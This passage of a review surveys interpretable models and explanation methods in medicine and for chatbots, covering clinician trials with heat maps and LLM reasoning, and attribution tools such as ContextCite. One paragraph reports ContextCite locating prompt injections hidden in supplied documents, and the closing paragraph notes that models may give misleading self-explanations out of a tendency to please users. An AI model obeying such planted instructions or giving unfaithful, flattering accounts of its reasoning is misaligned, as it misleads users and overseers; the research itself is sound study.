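Chang, Caruana and colleagues showed that the curves can depend heavily on the training procedure. They trained two versions of the EBM on data about whether defendants in Broward County reoffended. The standard version goes through all the features in turn, while the other always picks the feature that reduces the error most. Their AUCs were almost identical, at 0.743 and 0.745, but the standard version showed a clear effect of race and the other showed almost none, probably because features correlated with race accounted for it instead. An auditor who saw only the second model could easily have concluded that race didn't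 matter.

They recommend the standard version because it spreads effects over more features, which makes such patterns easier to see. They also argue that leaving features out harms minorities. When they removed race from the standard model, its error rose by 0.1% overall and by 6% for Asian defendants. There were only 31 Asian defendants, though, so the 6% rise could easily be due to chance.

Chang and colleagues' intensive care model also seemed to show an effect of treatment. The risk of death rose with systolic blood pressure but dipped near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues say that doctors use these values as treatment thresholds, so patients just above one of them get more aggressive care and die less often. A smoother kind of additive model missed the dips.

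One of their own tests makes this explanation less certain. They trained the EBM on artificial outcomes generated from a smooth blood-pressure curve with no dips, and it still learned a drop at 175 and a jump at 225. Some of the detail in the original curve may therefore come from the way EBMs learn, and a doctor who already knows the treatment thresholds could find a convincing reason for a dip that isn't real.

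*Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) treats having many equally accurate models as a chance to give each user the one that suits them best. This might make models easier to read, but if users prefer curves that match their expectations, they will tend to choose models that hide patterns like the asthma one.

### Harm that looks like accuracy

The asthma pattern was easy to notice because it contradicted what doctors believed. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes the danger of predictions that look right. It shows formally that a model can harm patients once doctors act on it and still rank patients by risk as well as before.

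An invented example shows how this can happen. A hospital treats 200 patients with a serious illness. Of the 100 with advanced disease, 60 die, and of the 100 with early disease, 20 die. A model that predicts high risk for advanced disease has an AUC of 0.71. The hospital then stops treating the high-risk patients because it considers treatment futile, and 80 of every 100 patients with advanced disease die. The model's AUC rises to 0.80 because the hospital's decision caused 20 more deaths among the patients predicted to be at high risk.

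An intelligible model would not have prevented this. It would show a high score for advanced disease, and every doctor who read it would agree. Doctors would eventually have noticed the asthma error, because "low-risk" patients would have started dying at home, but here the deaths confirm the prediction. To detect the harm, the hospital would have to compare patients treated with and without the model's advice, ideally in a randomised trial.

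### Can people use the clarity?

Readable models help only if people notice their flaws. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a model with either two features or eight. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions, which were the same either way.

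People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at working out what it would predict. But seeing the weights did not make people follow the model more closely, and it made them worse at correcting its large mistakes. The model made these mistakes on unusual apartments, such as a one-bedroom with three bathrooms that it badly overpriced. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from what was unusual about the apartment.

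This is a problem for anyone who wants to show doctors a model's workings at every decision. It applies less to the pneumonia model, because the experts found the asthma pattern by studying the model before anyone used it, when they had no particular patient to assess.

A study by Hegselmann and colleagues (2020) came closer to that situation. Twelve clinicians reviewed eight graphs from a GA2M trained on a clinical task and judged whether statements about them were true or false. They were right 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and typically felt certain they had understood. The researchers concluded that doctors can read such graphs, though complicated ones caused more trouble. But a safety check is not very reassuring if doctors get about one statement in six wrong while feeling certain. Even a doctor who reads a graph correctly must then realise that a falling curve reflects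 treatment.

*NODE-GAM* (2021) cites a study by Kaur and colleagues (2020) in which people answered questions more accurately with an additive model than with SHAP. This result supports Rudin's preference for intelligible models over explained black boxes. But the study itself concluded that data scientists trusted both kinds of tool too much, and that few could accurately describe what the graphs showed.

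### Tools, and use in hospitals

Microsoft's InterpretML software made EBMs freely available in 2019. *GAM Changer* (2021) let users edit them by selecting part of a curve on the screen and moving, flattening or smoothing it. As editing becomes easier, it matters more who is allowed to do it and whether they record their reasons.

Language models may help with models that have too many terms for a person to read. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs* (2023), Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues converted an additive model's graphs into text and gave them to OpenAI's GPT-4 one at a time. GPT-4 could describe the graphs, point out patterns that conflicted with general knowledge and suggest reasons for them. Because the method handles each graph separately, it could in principle cover all the terms of the readmission model. A language model may remember the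 asthma story because it is so well known, so a fair test would use new patterns that researchers had planted. A language model that looks for surprises would also miss the kind of harm van Amsterdam and colleagues describe, where the graph contains nothing surprising.

Documented clinical use of intelligible models is still modest. GAM Changer's developers reported in 2022 that physicians had started using it to investigate and fix models of pneumonia and sepsis risk, a step that comes before using those models on patients. Doctors have gone further with 2HELPS2B, a simpler intelligible model that Struck, Ustun and colleagues published in 2017. It is a short checklist that adds up points from a hospital patient's history and brain-wave recording to estimate seizure risk. An algorithm from Rudin's group chose the items and the points, and doctors have used the score to decide how long to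 keep monitoring a patient. Using the model still affects the data, because a silent seizure goes unrecorded if a low score has ended the patient's monitoring early.

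## What do explanations do to clinicians' trust and diagnoses?

Clinicians should be able to use explanations well, because they know which parts of an image or a patient's record matter. Ferrario and Loi's imaginary dermatologist overruled an AI after seeing that it had relied on pixels away from the lesion. Researchers have since tested whether real clinicians catch errors this way. Many also measured trust, confidence or agreement with the AI, which often changed even when accuracy did not.

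### Heat maps of the wrong body part

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each case included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

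Each clinician saw two cases without AI and six with an AI's predictions. Three of the six predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see the predictions alone and 226 to see explanations as well. The explanations were heat maps laid over the X-ray to show which areas the model had used most. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heat maps for the age-based model highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as bone density.

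Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the AI's predictions added or took away, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Predictions only | Predictions with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The explanations did not undo the harm done by the biased models. Diagnostic accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points less when clinicians saw heat maps, a reduction of about a fifth in the harm, and that difference could easily be due to chance (−2.7 to +7.2). Even a 7.2-point difference would leave more than a third of the harm.

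This result is discouraging because the fault was visible in the heat maps. The US Food and Drug Administration had asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it. But to benefit from the heat maps, a clinician had to know what the colours meant, realise that bone density has little to do with pneumonia, and then reject the prediction. Each clinician also saw only three biased predictions, so they had little chance to notice a pattern.

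### More trust, but not clearly better diagnoses

A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a model's diagnosis, but not which features the model detected there. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system that gives reasons in dermatologists' terms. Fourteen dermatologists labelled 3,611 magnified photographs of skin, marking features such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge of a lesion. The system learned to detect these features, and it diagnoses melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, if it finds at least two that indicate the disease. It then lists the features and outlines where it found them.

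The researchers asked 116 clinicians to tell melanomas from harmless moles in three phases: without AI, with the AI's diagnoses, and with the diagnoses plus explanations. The clinicians' balanced accuracy (the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles classified correctly) rose from 66.2% without AI to 72.3% with the AI's diagnoses. The table shows what changed when the researchers added explanations.

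| | AI's diagnosis only | Diagnosis with explanation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% | 0.34 |
| Agreement with the AI | 77.1% | 79.5% | 0.009 |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% | 0.126 |
| Confidence in own diagnosis (average score) | 7.52 | 7.78 | below 0.0001 |
| Trust in the AI's diagnosis (average score) | 6.72 | 6.95 | below 0.0001 |

Explanations raised trust, confidence and agreement, but any gain in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. Clinicians may also have followed more of the AI's mistakes, though the study included too few mistakes to be sure.

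The increases in trust and confidence are smaller than the paper's headline figures. Chanda and colleagues report that trust rose by 17.5% and confidence by 12.3%, but each rises by about 3.5% when the average scores they give for different groups of images are combined, as in the table. The larger figures seem to be averages of the percentage change for every image, which exaggerates increases. If one score doubles from 2 to 4 and another halves from 4 to 2, the changes are +100% and −50%, which average +25% even though the average score stays the same.

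Clinicians' trust was also poorly calibrated to the system's confidence. In the last phase, the system displayed its confidence, but trust averaged 6.95 when confidence was high and 6.96 when it was low. Trust depended far more on whether the AI agreed with the clinician, averaging 7.55 when it did and 4.8 when it did not.

Every participant saw the explanations last, so some of the changes may have come from getting used to the system. A later study with a more encouraging result has the same problem. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tracked the eye movements of dermatologists as they used an improved version of the system. Among 76 dermatologists, balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% with the AI's diagnoses alone to 82.7% with explanations, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.013). Thirty-four dermatologists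 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

However, the dermatologists diagnosed the same 16 images both times, with explanations the second time. The 2.8-point gain is less than half an image per person, and seeing the images again might explain it. Eye-tracking showed that dermatologists looked harder when they disagreed with the AI, as their eyes stopped at more points on the screen. That is desirable when checking advice, but it also happened without the explanations.

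### Chest X-rays and brain scans

The form of an explanation can affect how carefully clinicians check advice. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites an experiment on this by Prinster and colleagues (2024), who compared two kinds of explanation for an AI's diagnoses from chest X-rays. What they called local explanations drew boxes around the areas that had led to the diagnosis. Global explanations, which were meant to show how the AI worked in general, presented a typical X-ray of the same condition for comparison.

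The participants were 220 US physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each diagnosed eight X-rays with simulated AI advice, which was right for six and wrong for two.

| | Boxes | Typical X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time spent on the advice | 19 seconds | 23 seconds |

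Boxes improved accuracy when the AI's advice was right. When it was wrong, the small difference in accuracy was not significant, though there were too few such cases for a reliable test. Physicians with boxes also accepted the AI's advice faster, whether it was right or wrong, which the researchers interpreted as reliance without verification. Yet physicians with and without boxes did not differ significantly in how useful they found the advice or how confident they felt.

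Every physician in that experiment saw an explanation, so it cannot show whether either kind of explanation is better than none. It does show that wrong advice can strongly affect experts. Dratsch and colleagues found the same in an experiment without explanations. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that very experienced radiologists in the Dratsch study rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when an AI's suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly.

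Some favourable trials gave clinicians only correct advice, so anything that made them defer to it more would look like an improvement. In one such trial, a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues, marks on chest X-rays helped internal and emergency physicians diagnose more accurately but made no significant difference to radiologists. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also used only correct advice, and acknowledges that wrong advice could impair performance.

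The best evidence that explanations can help comes from an experiment in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports a balanced accuracy of 83.8% for the group given explanations and 79.1% for the group without them, a gain of 4.7 percentage points (1.1 to 8.3). Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the gain must have come from fewer false alarms. This is still valuable because false alarms can lead to needless scans and biopsies.

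*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's predictions and 88.5% when they also saw heat maps. Only the improvement from adding the predictions was statistically significant. Most of these results fit the general meta-analyses, in which AI advice helps people much more than the explanations that come with it.

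### Prescribing in intensive care

Many medical decisions, unlike most diagnoses, have no agreed right answer. Doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, often disagree about how much fluid and vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, to give. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) therefore measured how much AI advice changed doctors' prescriptions.

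The researchers asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses for 16 patients each, drawn from a set of 24. For each patient, the doctor saw either no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI's recommended doses, or those recommended doses with a list of the features that had most influenced the AI's recommendation. They then compared the doses with those chosen for the same patient without advice. Fluid doses differed by an average of 90 millilitres an hour with the AI's recommendation and 85 with the explained recommendation. For vasopressor, the average difference was the same with and without explanations. The AI clearly influenced the doctors, but the explanations did not add to its influence.

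The doctors also gave the explanations low ratings for usefulness, with doctors in training rating them 2.22 and senior doctors 1.97 on a scale from 1 to 5. Some commented that the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible. Doctors who found the explanations more useful were no more likely to follow the explained advice. Nagendran and colleagues concluded that clinicians' own reports are a doubtful way to evaluate explanations, and the unchanged ratings in the chest X-ray experiment support that conclusion.

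Better explanations might still have an effect, even though these had none. A list of features is a very basic explanation, and the AI's recommendation alone may already have persuaded everyone who could be persuaded. We also cannot tell from this study whether moving towards the AI's dose was good for the patient. A later experiment, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, addressed this by including unsafe recommendations. Doctors examined simulated patients and chose doses before seeing the AI's recommendation, then changed their prescriptions in 46% of trials.

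### Explanations written by a language model

Language models can give their reasons in sentences, which clinicians can check against medical knowledge more easily than a coloured patch. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, with 101 US radiologists and GPT-4, by then an old model. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans.

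The researchers randomly divided the radiologists into four groups. One had no AI. Another saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a third saw GPT-4's five most likely diagnoses with a brief justification for each, and the fourth saw step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

| | Plain diagnosis | Five diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
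| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first diagnosis) | 80% |
| How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis | 25% to 31% | 63% to 80% | 30% |

Only the step-by-step group did significantly better than the group with no AI. It also beat the plain-diagnosis group by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues concluded that seeing the model's reasoning helps physicians identify and correct its errors.

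The figures support that conclusion only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list of five diagnoses. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a plain diagnosis, so their advantage over that group must have come mostly from other things. One was better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not. They were also somewhat more willing to follow correct advice, and did so 94% of the time even when the reasoning contained errors.

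Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the format from the quality of the advice. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. But when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with five diagnoses and 89.6% with a plain diagnosis, and step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant effect. That comparison uses fewer cases and drops the ones where format might matter most, so it doesn't settle whether the format itself matters.

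The radiologists rated all three formats about equally helpful, but the list of five led them to follow far more wrong diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list can seem complete and discourage people from considering anything that isn't on it.

### Counting studies of trust

Reviewers have mostly asked whether explanations raise clinicians' trust. For *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (2024), Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues searched for studies published up to March 2023 and found ten that had measured this with practising clinicians.

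| Effect on trust | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Raised | 5 |
| Raised or lowered, depending on the explanation | 2 |
| No significant effect | 2 |
| No conclusion | 1 |

None of the ten studies found that explanations only lowered trust. Five found that explanations raised it, but this is weak evidence because several of the five were small or only asked clinicians for their opinion. In one, researchers asked 295 physicians in Taiwan whether explanations increased their trust. In another, about 70% of pathology professionals agreed that explanations had raised their trust and about 10% disagreed. A third had only ten physicians, and a fourth did not clearly report how many clinicians took part. Rosenbacke and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be at least moderate in all ten studies.

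Question wording can also favour a positive answer. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists statements that researchers have asked clinicians to rate, including "The application enhances my trust in AI predictions". A clinician who agrees is giving an opinion about what caused their trust, and clinicians do not always notice how an explanation has affected them.

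One of the two mixed results comes from a study by Naiseh and colleagues of 41 physicians and pharmacists making decisions about chemotherapy. Participants were more inclined to accept the AI's recommendations when these came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them recognise incorrect recommendations. Participants also tended to skip long or repetitive explanations.

Newer reviews don't give a much firmer answer. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* discusses ten studies of explainability and cites five as finding that physicians' trust rises with it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* looked for calibrated trust and found reports of it in 11 of 57 studies. In one of these, overall, explanations helped clinicians accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. But three of the 11 also reported problems such as overreliance.

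The quality of the evidence remains a problem. The review of medical imaging that describes the neurosurgeons rated only eight studies, or 15.7%, at low risk of bias. One of the eight was Mertes and colleagues' test of counterfactual X-rays, in which few participants had any experience in health care.

### Are explanations of individual cases a false hope?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that current methods offer a "false hope" of explaining an AI's output for a particular patient. They wanted hospitals to rely instead on validation, which means testing the AI on many patients whose outcomes are known. These patients can come from the same source as the training data (internal validation) or from elsewhere (external validation).

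A central objection to such explanations is that a heat map shows which area influenced the AI but not which feature in it, so clinicians have to infer the feature themselves. Chanda and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that diagnoses melanoma and highlights the lower left of a lesion. A dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature there will assume that the AI used it, but the AI may have reacted to something else in the same area, such as a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark. The explanation then seems to confirm the diagnosis, even though it has only shown the dermatologist where to look for a reason. Validation avoids this problem because it measures how often the AI is right, regardless of which features it uses.

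The results from Jabbour and colleagues strongly support this side. Their heat maps showed that the biased models were using irrelevant features, but clinicians still made errors by following the models. A validation test would probably have caught a model that diagnosed pneumonia from a patient's age, because it would have been wrong so often. Nagendran and colleagues also cite a study of psychiatric prescribing in which explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately poor recommendations.

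Clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 points when they saw biased predictions without explanations, and by 9.1 points when they saw them with explanations. The experiment shows that heat maps failed to correct the harm from biased predictions, but gives no sign that they made it worse. Critics sometimes overstate this evidence. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), which argues for verifying AI systems instead of explaining them, cites the 9.1-point fall after saying that explanations can impair people's ability to detect errors.

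Chanda and colleagues accept that validation matters but argue that better explanations can close the gap. Their system names the feature it found as well as its location, so the dermatologist does not have to guess. This reasonably answers the melanoma example, but their results support it only weakly. Accuracy did not clearly improve in the first study, and the gain in the other may have come from participants seeing the same images a second time.

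A stronger reply is that explanations help people find faulty models before any patient depends on them. Validation can miss a fault that does not reduce accuracy. A model that learned the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data could have passed even an external test if other hospitals also treated asthmatic patients promptly, but experts spotted the pattern in a readable model. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in heart surgery, also says that post-hoc explanations make implausible behaviour detectable, but warns that they are approximations and can be unstable.

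The disappointing trials provide little evidence about whether heat maps help developers check a model. A clinician has one patient to diagnose and one heat map, whereas a developer can look through hundreds of heat maps solely to find faults. The developer would much more easily notice a pattern, such as bright patches on bone instead of lung. However, *Who Is the Surgeon Now*, a review of AI in orthopaedics, warns that a heat map can look sensible while the model relies on something irrelevant. Defending heat maps as a tool for developers is also compatible with much of the "false hope" argument, which is about reassuring a clinician treating a particular patient.

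That argument is harder to reconcile with accountability. Clinicians remain responsible for their diagnoses, so Chanda and colleagues think they are right to be cautious about an AI whose reasoning they cannot follow. According to the heart surgery review, a surgeon cannot reasonably act on a risk estimate that nobody can question. Clinicians also say they want explanations. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians and found that 88% thought it important for an AI to explain its diagnosis. One doctor interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* said that a plausible explanation would make them reconsider their own view.

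Validation cannot fully meet this need. A doctor who disagrees with an AI that is right 90% of the time still has to decide whether this patient is one of the exceptions, and may have to justify that decision to the patient or colleagues. An explanation can help if it gives the doctor something to check. In interviews for *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of cancer scans, radiologists valued one kind of explanation because they could compare it with the lesions they saw. Their confidence in the AI rose when the two matched and fell when they could see from the explanation that the AI had made an error.

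However, an explanation can make clinicians feel accountable without improving their decisions, because they can cite the AI's reasons even when the diagnosis is wrong. Half the physicians in Wagner and Schlippe's survey trusted false AI diagnoses across all the explanation methods tested. In Chanda and colleagues' first study, clinicians became more confident without becoming clearly more accurate.

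The orthopaedics review suggests that telling clinicians how uncertain the AI is may matter more than post-hoc explanations. Bansal and colleagues' confidence scores helped people judging reviews. But the dermatologists trusted the AI just as much when it reported low certainty, so showing clinicians its certainty may not be enough.

All the experiments described here used written cases, stored images or simulated patients, so mistakes harmed nobody. We have so far learned less about explanations from research in real care. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* compared an AI with dermatologists on patients at several German centres, but did not test explanations.

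## Can a chatbot's answers be explained in the same way?

The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment read reasons that GPT-4 had written for its own diagnoses. LIME instead alters the input and measures how the output changes. This is harder with a chatbot than with a classifier, so researchers have had to adapt LIME in several ways.

### What LIME needs and a conversation lacks

A chatbot runs on a language model, which produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability based on all the text so far, and the software picks one of the likelier tokens. Walker and Ewetz (2025) note in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* that each step is a classification, so existing attribution methods can explain it. But a 300-token answer takes 300 steps, and few people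 would read 300 explanations. To explain the answer as a whole, LIME needs a single number for it, like the probability of "Atheism" for a newsgroup post.

LIME also needs a fairly small set of parts that mean something on their own. A post has perhaps fifty distinct words, but a user may give a chatbot a long contract and ask about it. Deleting single words from the contract would change the answer very little.

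Another problem is that LIME runs a text classifier 5,000 times by default, and having a chatbot write 5,000 new answers would be slow and expensive. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) cites both this and the unlimited range of possible outputs as the reasons LIME is hard to apply to generated text.

LIME explains a model's prediction for one fixed input. In a conversation, the input grows with every turn and soon includes the chatbot's own earlier replies, which also need explaining.

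### Keeping the answer fixed

One way researchers get a single number is to keep the original answer, delete part of the input, and have the model calculate how probable that answer now is, instead of writing a new one. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the ones before it.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, used this idea to explain how an answer depends on text supplied with the question, such as web pages that a chatbot has found. Their method, also called ContextCite, usually treats each sentence of the supplied text as one part. It makes altered copies of the text, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half, and fits this formula to the results:

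log[ p(v) / (1 − p(v)) ] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here v₁ is 1 if the first sentence is present and 0 if it is missing, and so on for all *d* sentences. The term p(v) is the probability of the original answer, or of one statement in it, given the sentences that remain. The left-hand side is the log-odds, as in the pneumonia model. The weights w₁ to w_d are the explanation, and *b* is a baseline. ContextCite finds the weights with Lasso, which LIME also uses, so most sentences get a weight of zero. Unlike LIME, it counts all copies equally, so it needs no kernel width.

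In a hypothetical example, someone asks where the inventor of a pump was born. One sentence in the supplied text names Anna Berg as the inventor, and another gives her birthplace as Norway.

| Sentences kept | Probability of "Norway" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Birthplace only | 0.50 | 0 |
| Inventor only | 0.10 | −2.20 |
| Neither | 0.012 | −4.39 |

Weights of 2.20 for the inventor sentence and 4.39 for the birthplace sentence, with a baseline of −4.39, reproduce all four rows, though Lasso's penalty would shrink the weights a little. A weighted sum of plain probabilities could not reproduce the rows, because the inventor sentence adds 0.40 to the probability when the birthplace sentence is there and only about 0.09 when it isn't.

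The formula fits poorly when the text repeats a fact, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected. Suppose the text gives Berg's birthplace in two sentences, and every version names her as the inventor. The probability of "Norway" stays at 0.90 if either birthplace sentence remains and falls to 0.10 only if both are deleted. With all four versions counted equally, the best-fitting formula predicts that deleting one of the two sentences lowers the probability from 0.96 to 0.75, although it actually makes no difference. The researchers suggest setting aside a few altered copies to test the formula's predictions.

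### How accurate is it, and what does it cost?

ContextCite often needs only 32 altered copies of a text, even a long one. In one example, the model answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, and two of those sentences accounted for most of the answer. When so few sentences matter, the number of copies needed grows only slowly with the length of the text.

The researchers tested ContextCite on two small language models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, which answered questions and summarised news articles. They measured how much the answer's probability fell when they removed the top-ranked sentences, and how well the weights predicted the effect of random deletions. With 32 copies, ContextCite matched or beat every rival method they tried, including one that deletes a single sentence at a time.

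The researchers also tested ContextCite on prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document to control the chatbot's answer. ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential part of the text more than 95% of the time, although some of the test sets were small. In one apparent failure, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake, New York, and ContextCite pointed to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire, not to the planted attack. But the model refused even without the attack. ContextCite had revealed an unexpected influence on the model's output, as LIME did with the word "Posting".

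The researchers estimate that explaining an answer takes about 32 times as much computation as producing it, though the same 32 runs can be used to explain every statement in the answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes a faster method that uses attention weights, numbers inside the model that control how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. The method needs about 64,000 runs, as many as ContextCite uses to explain 2,000 answers, to learn which attention weights best predict the effect of deletions. After this one-time training, it can explain a new answer in less than half the time of a single run, about as accurately as a ContextCite-style formula fitted to many runs. It needs access to the inside of the model, which companies with closed chatbots don't usually give.

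### Working from text alone

Some companies let outsiders see only the text a model produces, without any probabilities. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, introduced MExGen, which can work with text alone. For each altered input, the model writes a new answer, and a separate program scores how similar it is to the original. MExGen's version of LIME then chooses the weights *w* that minimise

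Σ π(z) · [ w·z − S(z) ]² + λR(w)

This is LIME's formula with a similarity score, S(z), in place of the classifier's probability. Here *z* lists which parts are present, and λR(w) penalizes complexity. If the model's probabilities are available, S(z) can instead be the average log-probability of the original answer's tokens.

To limit the number of runs, MExGen scores whole sentences first and splits only the most important ones into phrases or words. It also makes the number of copies proportional to the number of parts, so with ten copies per part, a 40-sentence article takes 400 runs at the sentence level.

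The researchers deleted parts of the input in order of importance, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured how far the score for the original answer fell. Higher figures in the table mean a method found more influential parts. Figures cannot be compared across rows.

| Task and model | MExGen's LIME | One part at a time | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short news summaries, DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
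| Short news summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| Longer news summaries, DistilBart | 13.5 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| Longer news summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Questions about a paragraph, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

MExGen's LIME did better than PartitionSHAP, the SHAP software's standard method for text, in all five rows. But deleting one part at a time did nearly as well in three of them, which suggests that much of the benefit came from dividing the text sensibly rather than from LIME's regression. The models tested are also much weaker than today's chatbots.

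Like the original LIME, ContextCite and MExGen's LIME cannot show that two parts matter only together. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) fitted boosted trees to a model's outputs and used the trees to identify the important combinations. The result reproduced the outputs about 20% more faithfully than a weighted sum. As the number of runs increased, ProxySPEX kept improving after the weighted sum had stopped. However, at the settings they tested, ProxySPEX needs about 1,300 to 5,300 runs for an input with 100 parts, compared with ContextCite's 32.

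### What the supplied text leaves unexplained

Many chatbots print links beside their claims that are supposed to lead to supporting pages. ContextCite looks for the sentences that caused the model to make a claim, which may not be sentences that support it. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, ContextCite can still identify the misread sentence, even though no sentence supports the claim.

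Conversely, a sentence can get a low score even though it states the answer. If the model learned in training that Berg was born in Norway, deleting the birthplace sentence hardly affects the answer. Low scores for every sentence suggest that the answer came from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted. They do not show where in the weights the information is, which training documents it came from, or whether it is true. When someone asks a question without supplying any text, these methods can delete only the words of the question.

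Answers can also depend indirectly on the supplied text. If a document says that a man was born in 1990, a model might write, "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The second sentence follows from the first, and ContextCite leaves the first in place when it removes parts of the document, so it may find no source for the man's age.

Walker and Ewetz address this by measuring how much each sentence of the answer depends on every earlier sentence, including those the model wrote. They scale these influences to add up to 1 and multiply them along each path. Suppose the age sentence depends 80% on the birth-year sentence and 20% on the question, and the birth-year sentence depends 90% on the document and 10% on the question. The document's share is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the question gets the other 0.28. A method that counted only direct influence would give the document no share. Tracing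 these paths made several attribution methods 40% more faithful on average. But the method discards negative influences to make the shares add up, so it cannot show that a sentence counted against the answer.

The same problem grows as a conversation gets longer. Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, give the example of an airline's AI agent that tells a customer, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". An ordinary attribution method pointed to the previous message, which confirmed that the booking was cancelled but did not mention insurance. Tokengeist applies the method again to each message it finds, working back through the conversation. It reached the message in which the customer said they were ill and the database record showing they were insured.

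With four small models doing the tracing, ordinary attribution found 11% to 38% of the original sources, while Tokengeist found 82% to 94%. But other AI models had written the answer key, and in most of the tests the conversation was written by a different model from the one tracing it. Such a trace helps with checking a claim because it shows where the information could have come from, but it is weaker evidence of what influenced the agent. Results were similar in smaller tests where the same model wrote and traced the conversation.

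### Asking the model for its reasons

A user can also ask a chatbot why it gave an answer. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some products display it. Such self-explanations are easy to get and can cover knowledge from training as well as the supplied text. But they are also generated text, and nothing guarantees that they describe how the model reached its answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that asking for an explanation may change the answer, and that a model may give coherent but misleading reasons because of bias or a tendency to please the user.

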